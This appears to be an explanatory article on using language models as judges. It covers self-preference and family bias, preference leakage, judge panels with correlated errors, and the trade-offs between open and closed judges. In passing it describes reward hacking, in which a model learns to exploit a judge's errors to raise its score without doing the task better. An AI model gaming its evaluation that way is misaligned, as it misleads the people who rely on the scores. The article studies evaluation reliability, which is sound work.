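The judge marks a model's answer correct whenever it matches the judge's own. The weaker model gains nine points for mistakes it shares with the judge and loses five for correct answers that the judge got wrong. The stronger model gains three and loses fifteen, so the measured gap between the models is 14 points instead of the true 30.

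Real judges can do better than this because they are given an answer to grade and may recognise a correct solution they wouldn't have produced. The example is closest to verification without a reference.

### Do judges favour their own answers?

A judge may also overrate answers that it or a related model wrote. This tendency, called *self-preference*, is hard to measure because a strong model's own answers may be better than the others.

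Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by using criteria that a program can check, such as "no commas" or a test that code must pass. They counted how often a judge marked a failed criterion as met, then divided this error rate on the judge's own answers by the rate on answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

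On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for Qwen3-235B. GPT-5's high ratio compares small error rates, since 97% of its verdicts were correct. Difficulty doesn't fully explain the ratio, which was still between 7 and 15 in three groups of answers that were about equally hard to judge.

The effect also appeared on HealthBench, where judges grade medical conversations against criteria written by people. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5 gave itself over four points more than its general leniency would predict. The two Llama 4 models showed no self-preference there. These results are less certain than those for code because Pombal and colleagues had to use the majority vote of five judges as the reference.

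Self-preference also depends on the evaluation format. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, it was much stronger in pairwise comparisons than in ratings or rubric checks. A multi-task judge might therefore favour its own answers in one format but not in another.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges favour other models from their own family in *Who Judges Matters*. They used larger models from four open-weight families as judges and collected 9,312 pairwise verdicts on answers from smaller models. To separate favouritism from quality, they compared how different judges treated the same answers. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7% of the available support, while the other three judges gave them 42.1% on average, a difference of 7.6 points. The difference averaged 6.7 points across the four families.

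A simpler test that only compared how much the Yi judge supported each family's answers would have missed its bias. The judge supported Yi's answers no more than other families' answers, but Yi's answers were the weakest, so an unbiased judge would have supported them less.

Familiar wording may explain part of the judges' bias toward their own model family. The judges assigned about twice as much probability per token to text from their own family as to other text, and accounting for this reduced the measured bias by 61%. Familiarity may not be the cause, though, since something else could make an answer both more predictable and more appealing to the judge. The models date from 2024, so newer families may differ.

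### Self-preference or a question that is too hard?

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that most measured self-preference arises because judges are tested on questions they find hard. Studies often take questions that the judge answered incorrectly and count how often it prefers its wrong answer to a right one. On such questions, the judge might also prefer another model's wrong answer to the right one.

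To test this, the researchers replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge was just as likely to choose the substitute, its original choice was no evidence of self-preference. When they applied this check to four earlier experiments, the judges' uncertainty accounted for about 90% of the measured self-preference, and around half of the results were no longer statistically significant. But on one set of open-ended questions, Gemma-2-9B was still 23 percentage points more likely to choose its own inferior answer than a similar one from another model.

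This could also explain part of the family effect, since a judge is likely to miss mistakes that it shares with other models in its family. Awuni and colleagues found that the effect didn't shrink when they controlled for human verdicts on the answers. But those verdicts measure an answer's quality, and its mistakes may still be harder for one judge to detect than for another.

If Roytburg and colleagues are right, choosing a judge from another company often won't solve the problem. A judge that can't answer a question may accept wrong answers from any model, so the team needs a judge that can answer it or a trustworthy reference answer.

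*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also found little self-preference when judges didn't know who had produced the work. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200, then all ten judged the selections. Most gave their own selections higher scores on average. The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores.

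The bias returned when the researchers labeled who had made each selection. Judges scored a selection about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was described as "your own" than when it was attributed to another language model. All ten judges showed this effect, and it was equally strong when the label was false. This is a reason to remove any sign of who wrote an answer, but that may not be enough for ordinary text. The experiment deliberately excluded writing style, which a judge might find familiar even without a label.

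### When the judge's preferences are in the training data

A model can also learn a judge's preferences before the test begins, as *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed. Three models each wrote answers to the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers then trained separate copies of two smaller base models, called students, on each set of answers. The three original models judged the students against each other on two benchmarks.

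To measure the bias, the researchers compared the win rate w₁ that a judge gave its own student with the win rate w₂ that the other judge gave the same student. With m as the average of the two, the bias for that student is:

(w₁ − m) / m

The leakage score for a pair of judges is the average of the scores for their two students. If each judge gives its own student a win rate of 60% and the other judge gives that student 40%, the pair's score is 20%.

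| Pair of judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Both pairs with high scores include Gemini. The low score for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 doesn't prove that they judged fairly. If the two models have similar preferences, each would favour both students, and a measure that compares the two judges would not detect this bias.

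The bias grew with the share of training data that came from the related model, and it was largest for the smallest students. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mostly pick up surface features such as format. They also count models as related when one learned from another's output or both belong to the same family. This matters for many open judges because developers trained them on verdicts or explanations from GPT-4, Llama or Qwen models. Such a judge may favour a chatbot that learned from the same teacher, even though the two have different names and developers.

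This experiment comes close to reusing one judge in training and testing, since the same model wrote answers that influenced the student and then graded the student. A judge that only filters or rewards answers might have a weaker effect. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without doing the task better, but they haven't tested this in training.

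### How much does a panel help?

The usual remedy is to have several models vote. According to Kohli's summary, Verga and colleagues (2024) found that panels of smaller models from different families outperformed single large judges on six datasets. Feng and colleagues report that panels improved results on their consistency test by up to 15%. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of five was at least as accurate on IFEval as its members and showed less self-preference, though some remained.

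Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel of judge models contains. Nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, each judged 1,000 pairs of sentences from the MNLI dataset. They decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and a verdict counted as an error if it differed from the most common human label.

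If k judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, the average of their votes is only as stable as the average of this many independent votes:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the effective number of votes was:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Five judges would provide the equivalent of 1.96 independent judges. At the same average correlation, adding more judges could never raise that number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

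Kohli repeated the test on two similar datasets and on pairwise comparisons from RewardBench. The last column of the table shows how accurate the panel would have been if the judges had kept their individual error rates but made their errors independently.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
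| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single judge matched or clearly beat the panel every time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. On 29 of those items, they all gave the same wrong label, so unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time.

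Using judges from different companies made little difference. The average correlation between two judges' errors was about 0.44 within the same model family and 0.39 across families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most similar errors, with a correlation of 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike and reduced the panel to 1.94 effective votes.

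Ambiguous items could explain part of this result. Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which people disagreed, so some "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes, and RewardBench has definite labels. The type of task is a more important limit, because three of the four datasets test inferences about short texts and none requires a judge to rate a long report or review a large program.

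Comparing the panel with the best judge also favours that judge, because a team can't identify it without labelled examples. On MNLI, the panel was 4.5 points more accurate than the nine judges' average of 67.5%, which is the accuracy a team would expect from picking a judge at random. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge on SNLI but scored only 68.3% on MNLI, below the panel. Verga and colleagues' results are compatible with Kohli's, because a panel protects a team from a poor choice of judge but can't remove mistakes that most of its members share.

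### Weighting the votes

Weighting judges by their accuracy hardly helped in Kohli's tests. The best stable method raised accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5%, closing about a tenth of the gap to the accuracy that independent judges would reach.

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *CARE*. Their method treats each score as a mixture of true quality and other influences that several judges share, such as a preference for long answers. It uses correlations between the judges' scores to separate these influences, and normally takes the strongest one to be quality. Across 12 benchmarks, it reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with existing ways of combining scores.

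That figure isn't directly comparable with Kohli's, which uses a different measure. The AlphaNLI improvement, for example, closed a tenth of Kohli's gap but reduced the panel's errors by about 7%. CARE could still do better than the methods Kohli tested, since it models shared causes of error directly. Its main weakness is that it assumes quality is the strongest shared influence on the judges. If the judges agree more about length than about quality, CARE could mistake length for quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to guard against this.

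The choice of panel members also affects which candidate wins. In Awuni and colleagues' study, 18.5% of outcomes differed between a panel balanced across the four families and one in which a judge shared a family with one of the two candidates.

### Five judges with almost the same ranking

There is also good evidence for using a single judge. In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) built a benchmark of 820 reasoning problems and tested 53 configurations, most of them a model at a particular reasoning setting. Five judges graded every answer. When the researchers estimated the configurations' abilities separately from each judge's grades, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.996.

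The judges did differ in leniency, by up to 8.2 percentage points. The researchers corrected for this with a statistical model:

y = a(θ − b) + γ + ε

Here y is the transformed score, θ is the tested model's ability, b is the problem's difficulty, and a is how well the problem separates strong models from weak ones. γ is the judge's leniency, and ε is the remaining error. After this correction, grades from any one of the five judges put every configuration within three places of its overall rank.

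The judges didn't obviously favour models from their own families either. Claude 4.5 Haiku's grades put Claude 4.7 Opus 13th, while the combined ranking put it 10th. GPT-5.4 Mini's grades put its own high-reasoning answers 32nd, compared with 29th overall.

The leniency correction solves a problem that can arise when teams try to avoid self-preference. In *Enginuity* (2026), a benchmark of engineering diagrams, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Chat graded each other's answers instead of their own. If one judge was several points more lenient than the other, the comparison between the models would be wrong by that amount.

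GIM's design makes the judges' work unusually easy. They receive an expert's reference answer, and for most problems they check one narrow criterion at a time. Each problem took about 11 hours of human work to write and review. The tested models range from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 Pro, and a wide range of ability makes a high correlation easier to achieve. Averaging over hundreds of problems also cancels many individual errors. The correlation between judges' scores was lower for single problems, at 0.919, so a team that needs the right verdict on a particular answer should rely less on the 0.996 correlation.

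### Agreement without accuracy

A high correlation between judges doesn't show that they are right. Suppose the judges' average scores for a set of models depend on three independent things: the models' true ability, a bias that all the judges share and each judge's own error. If their variances are V_Q, V_C and V_E, the correlation between two judges is:

(V_Q + V_C) / (V_Q + V_C + V_E)

The correlation between one judge and true ability is:

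√[V_Q / (V_Q + V_C + V_E)]

If true ability has a variance of 1, the judges' shared bias 0.5 and each judge's own error 0.005, the judges' scores have a correlation of 0.997 with each other but only 0.82 with true ability. Testing on more problems reduces each judge's own error but not the shared bias, so the judges agree even more closely while their ranking stays wrong. GIM's narrow criteria probably keep the shared bias much smaller than in this example, but we can't confirm that from the judges' agreement.

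*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) gives an example of a bias shared by judge models. The study asked models to describe their own behaviour, then had both people and judge models rate samples of it. The judges' ratings tended to match the models' self-descriptions, but the human ratings didn't, so a researcher who used only judges could have concluded that the self-descriptions were accurate. The judges also relied more heavily on length when rating wordiness, with a correlation of 0.87 between their ratings and response length, compared with 0.44 for people. Adding more judges with the same bias would make the ratings steadier but no more accurate.

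### Checks of a different kind

When a program can check a criterion, it is often the best choice. It can run code or count words without preferring a familiar style. The test system in *Beyond Leaderboards* uses judges only for criteria that a program can't compute. This can also save money. In one of the paper's tests, 1,802 judge calls cost more than twice as much as the work they graded. But programs can miss errors too, such as when faulty code passes a weak set of tests.

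Any mistake in a reference answer affects every judge that uses that answer. Under GIM's prompt, judges must accept the reference for exact-answer problems even when the model's answer seems more accurate. This makes grading consistent, and it makes the people who wrote and reviewed the reference solely responsible for its accuracy. If another language model writes the reference, it may contain the same errors the judge would have made alone.

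People are inconsistent too, but their errors seem less alike. Kohli estimated that ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the panel of nine models was worth. The estimate assumes that annotators are interchangeable, so it is approximate.

Some applications produce results that can be measured without a judge. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of methods for making web pages more prominent in AI search, warns that circularity is worst when one model rewrites a page, answers the search query and scores the result. It recommends keeping at least one measure that doesn't depend on a judge, such as whether the search engine cites the page or a user clicks on it. A judge's preferences can't directly inflate the number of clicks, although clicks don't show that a page is accurate.

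In the example with ten answers, the judge's average error is zero on a random sample but 1.09σ on the answers it chose, so people who check only random answers would miss this bias. A team that uses a judge to select or reward answers should have people label some of the winners, as well as the random sample it needs to correct the judge's pass rate. If the judge's scores keep rising during training while human ratings of the winners stay flat, the model is probably learning to exploit the judge's errors.

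## What can outsiders check when a judge is open?

Outsiders who download a judge's weights can keep one version, rerun it whenever they like and see how close each verdict was. They need the training data to find out who supplied the labels or whether the data included a test question, but most developers of open judges describe their data without publishing it in finished form. Outside tests have found many faults in open judges, but testers could have found most of them through an API.

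### What each kind of access allows

Once someone has downloaded a judge's weights, its developer can't alter or withdraw that copy. The user can also grade private material, such as medical records or unpublished exam questions, without sending it to another company. At two bytes per parameter, Selene Mini's 8 billion parameters take up about 16 GB, which fits on one high-end graphics card. A judge with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 GB.

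With the weights, outsiders can also see the probability the judge gives each possible verdict, which shows how close each decision was. Some API owners provide these probabilities too.

A model's name isn't enough to identify a version. Hugging Face, a website that hosts many open judges, records every change to a model's files. Selene Mini's download page, Atla's *Selene-1-Mini-Llama-3.1-8B*, had 31 entries in its history about two months after the model files first appeared. The latest entry only edited the description, but a change to the settings or to the template that formats the prompt can alter verdicts even when the weights stay the same. Researchers can show which version they used by citing the code of its entry, such as cf184d6.

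Outsiders can also check whether a judge's training data contain test questions, if they have the data. Xu and colleagues checked FARE's training data by searching for runs of words that also appeared in the test questions, but this method can miss a reworded question. An outsider with the data could try a better search. Xu and colleagues list their sources, but outsiders can't use that list alone to search the roughly 1.1 million examples the team made itself.

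Even a list of a judge's training datasets can help outsiders choose tests for it. Vu and colleagues name SummEval and MNLI among FLAMe's training datasets. Later researchers used these datasets to study contradictory verdicts and shared errors, but FLAMe's scores on either would be poor evidence of how it handles unfamiliar material.

A list of training data can also show where the labels came from, or that outsiders can't find out. Cao and colleagues took about 20,000 of CompassJudger-1's 900,000 training examples from their internal tests, in which unnamed "models with strong evaluation capabilities" gave the verdicts. Another 180,000 or so, a fifth of the total, were general instruction data from an internal collection.

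When a judge's prompts are public, outsiders can see what standard it applied. In FARE-8B's comparison prompt, Xu and colleagues tell the judge to pick the answer with the correct result if both contain errors. The judge may therefore prefer a lucky guess to sound reasoning with a mistake at the end. Their prompt for finding wrong steps numbers the steps from 0 and uses −1 for a solution without errors, so a tester who numbered them from 1 would count correct verdicts as mistakes.

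To repeat an evaluation in full, an outsider also needs the answers that the judge graded. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) introduced JETTS in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*. This benchmark tests whether judges can improve a model's output, for example by choosing the best of several attempts. They published up to ten answers per question, so anyone can test another judge at this task without running the models that wrote the answers. But to score revised answers on two of the eight datasets, users still need access to the API of OpenAI, a closed provider, according to the software instructions that Zhou, Xu and colleagues published as *JETTS*.

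### What six projects have released

| Judge | Weights | Training data | Code and prompts | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 | Yes | Yes | Grading code and prompts | Apache 2.0, with OpenAI's terms for generated data |
| CompassJudger | Yes | Sources listed for version 1, some of them internal | Code repository, sample prompt | Apache 2.0 for version 2 |
| Selene Mini | Yes | Sources only | Training prompts, sample code | Apache 2.0 |
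| FARE-8B | Yes | Sources only | Prompts, sample code | CC BY-NC 4.0 |
| SFR-Judge | No | Sources only | Repository linked in the paper | No weights to license |
| FLAMe | No | Public sources; release of the full collection promised | Prompt format in the paper | No weights to license |

Prometheus 2 is the closest to fully open. Its download page, prometheus-eval's *prometheus-7b-v2.0*, links to both training datasets and gives the full prompts. Most other downloadable judges come with only the weights and some prompts or sample code. OpenCompass' *CompassJudger-2*, for instance, includes two sizes of the newer CompassJudger but no training data.

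FLAMe is almost the reverse of these judges, with public labels but no public weights. In 2024, Vu and colleagues also promised to publish their standardised collection, which would save others from reassembling the 102 tasks.

Salesforce released FARE's weights but not SFR-Judge's. In 2024, Salesforce AI Research's *Accelerating Your Model Evaluation and Fine-tuning with SFR-Judge* listed the code as "coming soon", and the 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues links to a repository. But in the instructions for the JETTS benchmark, Zhou and colleagues explain that company policy prevents them from releasing SFR-Judge's weights or offering an API, though they hope to do so in future. Until then, outsiders can rerun JETTS with other judges, such as Prometheus 2 and Skywork-Critic, but not with SFR-Judge.

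Licences also limit what people can do with a downloaded judge. FARE-8B's licence forbids commercial use, so a company can't simply use it to grade a product. Prometheus 2 has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but according to prometheus-eval, the model and its datasets are also subject to OpenAI's terms because GPT-4 generated some of the data. A team that plans to build on such a judge should check both the licence and OpenAI's terms.

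### When a judge changes or disappears

A closed judge can change enough to reverse a published comparison. In July 2024, Vu and colleagues reported that FLAMe scored 86.0% on RewardBench and GPT-4o scored 84.7%. OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o that August, and Cao and colleagues list it at 86.7%, ahead of FLAMe. Different test settings might explain some of the change, but a reader who sees only "GPT-4o" in a results table can't tell which score to compare with FLAMe's.

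It can be hard to explain why two teams get different results from a closed judge, even without a known update. On EvalBiasBench, a set of 80 pairs that tests for common biases, Wang and colleagues reported 62.5% for GPT-4o-mini, while *Atla Selene Mini* reports 72.5%, a difference of eight verdicts. Wang and colleagues used random sampling and reported the better of two runs, and the teams may have used different prompts. Atla gives the date of the version it tested, which makes an unannounced change less likely, but outsiders can't inspect the model to rule one out.

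Published scores for open judges conflict too. RISE-Judge-32B, an open comparison judge, scores 46.9% on JudgeBench in Xu and colleagues' results and 63.9% in OpenCompass's. The exact percentages suggest that the teams used different test sets. Xu and colleagues' 46.86% matches 164 out of 350 pairs. OpenCompass's 63.87% matches 396 out of 620, the size of the full benchmark, and no whole number out of 350 gives that percentage. The scoring rules may also differ. Anyone can download the judge and test these explanations.

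Teams can't compare their own judge as reliably with one they can't run. *Atla Selene Mini* ranks its judge just above the smallest SFR-Judge, with an average of 0.756 against 0.749 across three kinds of task. Atla had to copy SFR-Judge's scores from its developers' report, where most of the comparison results came from the better of two runs. The 0.007 gap is therefore not enough to show which judge is better.

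Wang and colleagues had the same problem with FLAMe. On LLM-AggreFact, which tests whether documents support claims, they list FLAMe at 81.1% and their own largest SFR-Judge model at 78.6%. FLAMe's score came from a smaller sample. If that sample had 256 items, chance could shift the score by almost five points either way. Because neither judge's weights are public, outsiders can't run both on the full test.

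Users who rely on a hosting company can also lose access to an open-weight judge. DigitalOcean (2026) deprecated four open-weight models on 18 August, including Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B. Norman and colleagues used the first as a judge in 2026, and Qian and colleagues used the second. DigitalOcean told customers to switch to other models to avoid disruption. On 24 July, Baseten ended shared access to the models named in its notice *Model API Deprecation (GLM 5.1, GLM 5, Kimi K2.5, Nemotron Super 120B)*, but it invited customers who wanted to keep the old weights to arrange their own deployment.

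That offer is possible because the weights still exist outside the original developer's servers. When a company retires a closed judge, its users have to accept a replacement, which may not grade the same way. DigitalOcean suggested replacing Llama 3.3 70B with Llama 4 Maverick. Xu and colleagues tested a smaller model from Maverick's generation, Llama 4 Scout, at verifying answers against a reference. It scored higher than Llama 3.3 70B on the ordinary version of VerifyBench (90.0% to 83.3%) but lower on the hard version (48.5% to 54.7%). A team that made a similar switch midway through a study couldn't correct for it by adding a fixed number of points.

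### Why fixed weights can still give different verdicts

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits:

- (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100, because each intermediate result of 100.4 rounds to 100.
- 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101, because 100.8 rounds to 101.

A language model performs a huge number of such sums. Graphics processors split them into parts and combine the results, and the split can vary with the chip, the software, the number of processors and the batch size (the number of requests handled together). The batch size on a shared server depends on how many other people are using it, so the same request can produce slightly different numbers on the same machine.

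The rounding differences are tiny and matter only when two possible next words are almost tied. If a judge's internal scores are 12.031 for "A" and 12.030 for "B", the probability of A is only about 50.03%, and a rounding difference of 0.002 can reverse the order. Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't help, because the judge then picks the word with the highest score, and that word has changed.

A judge that writes a critique before its verdict has hundreds of chances to reach a near tie between two possible next words, far more than a judge that gives only a verdict. Once one word changes, the judge writes everything after it in a new context and may reach a different verdict. With a verdict-only judge, outsiders could also see from the probabilities that a reversed verdict had been nearly a toss-up both times.

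The developers' sample code shows how easily conditions can vary. Xu and colleagues run FARE-8B at temperature 0 and split it across eight graphics processors, so a user with only one processor might get slightly different results. Atla's code for Selene Mini picks words at random according to their probabilities, so repeated runs can differ even on identical hardware. It also limits output to 512 tokens, which could cut off a long critique before the verdict.

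These effects usually matter more for individual verdicts than for averages. If 10 verdicts out of 1,000 change, and each change is equally likely to raise or lower the score, the total typically moves by about three verdicts, or 0.3 points. Larger differences probably have other causes. For example, Cao and colleagues reported a RewardBench score of 83.1% for CompassJudger-1-7B, but their own project, OpenCompass, later listed it at 80.7%.

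Researchers can reduce the variation by fixing the hardware, software and batch size, or by using software that always adds numbers in the same order, which can be slower. They can also publish every verdict along with the scores, so that others can see which verdicts changed.

### What an open judge can still hide

A judge can give the same wrong verdict each time it is run. For example, rerunning Selene Mini on JudgeBench with the same settings should give roughly the same below-chance score.

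Written critiques don't fully solve this problem, because a critique can sound sensible without describing what led to the verdict. Salesforce presented SFR-Judge's explanations as a way of "avoiding the black-box nature" of judges that give only a verdict. But to make Selene Mini's training data, Atla chose the verdict first and then had a model argue for it. Selene Mini's critiques contradicted its verdicts in only about 0.1% of 3,000 test cases, so the two are consistent, but either could still be wrong.

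Wang and colleagues checked whether SFR-Judge's critiques were factual, since a judge can reach the right verdict and still invent details in its explanation. They used MetaCritique, in which GPT-4 splits a critique into simple claims and checks each one. The largest SFR-Judge scored 93.1% for factual precision, compared with 83.2% for a set of human critiques. This is good evidence that its critiques are mostly accurate, though it relies on GPT-4's judgment. But a true statement in a critique may not have influenced the verdict. For example, a judge could choose an answer for its bullet points and correctly praise it for being clear. A better test would remove the bullet points, keep the wording and see whether the verdict changes.

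If a judge learns from a closed model's labels, outsiders can't inspect that model. For Prometheus 2, they can't examine the version of GPT-4 that wrote explanations for its training data, though anyone can read those explanations and look for patterns, such as a preference for long answers.

The same problem can affect the benchmark used to test a judge. On Cao and colleagues' JudgerBench, GPT-4o scores 81.8% and the largest CompassJudger-1 scores 72.7%. But GPT-4o supplied the reference verdicts for two of the four measures in that average, so it automatically gets 100% on both. On the two measures that use human votes, GPT-4o averages 63.6% and CompassJudger-1 averages 61.3%. Because the researchers published the separate scores, readers can see that most of the nine-point gap comes from grading GPT-4o against its own verdicts.

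### The case for closed judges

The most practical argument for closed judges is accuracy. The best closed models clearly beat the open trained judges on hard questions of correctness, and a team may reasonably value that accuracy more than being able to inspect the judge. Openness is more important when other people need to check the result, as with a public leaderboard. A team can also grade everything with the closed judge and publish a second set of verdicts from an open one. Large disagreements would show readers where to look for errors, although agreement wouldn't prove that both judges were right.

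One argument for keeping a judge entirely private is that developers can tune their models to a public one, which may raise their scores without improving the answers. An API offers only limited protection, because developers can submit many answers and learn from the scores. A judge that nobody else can query is much harder to exploit, but readers then have to trust its owner's account of how well it works.

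A benchmark's organisers can avoid some of this conflict by publishing the judge and keeping the test questions private. Or they could keep the judge private during a competition, then release its weights and all its verdicts afterwards. Developers then couldn't practise on the judge, and outsiders could still check the results, but the organisers would need a new judge for the next round. A company that can't release its judge could let independent testers run it and publish what they find.

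### Faults that outsiders have found

Outside tests of open judges have uncovered serious problems. Cao and colleagues tested Self-taught Evaluator on English comparisons with human votes. The judge had scored 90.0% on RewardBench, but it agreed with the votes only 44.3% of the time, less often than a random choice between two answers would. They also found that many judges couldn't follow the grading instructions of common benchmarks, so some of the tests failed completely. These faults, like Selene Mini's low score on JudgeBench, appeared in the judges' ordinary output, so an API offered on the same terms would have been enough to find them.

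Information about training data has revealed problems that access through an API would not have. For example, readers can tell from Xu and colleagues' list of sources that FARE had an advantage on MATH and When2Call because it had trained on related data.

So far, researchers have used access to judges' internals more to explain faults than to find new ones. Awuni and colleagues needed the judges' probabilities to link family bias to familiar wording, and Girrbach and colleagues needed Prometheus 2's activations to show that they contained information missing from its ratings. Researchers could have found the bias and the poor ratings through an API that returned only verdicts, but not these possible causes.
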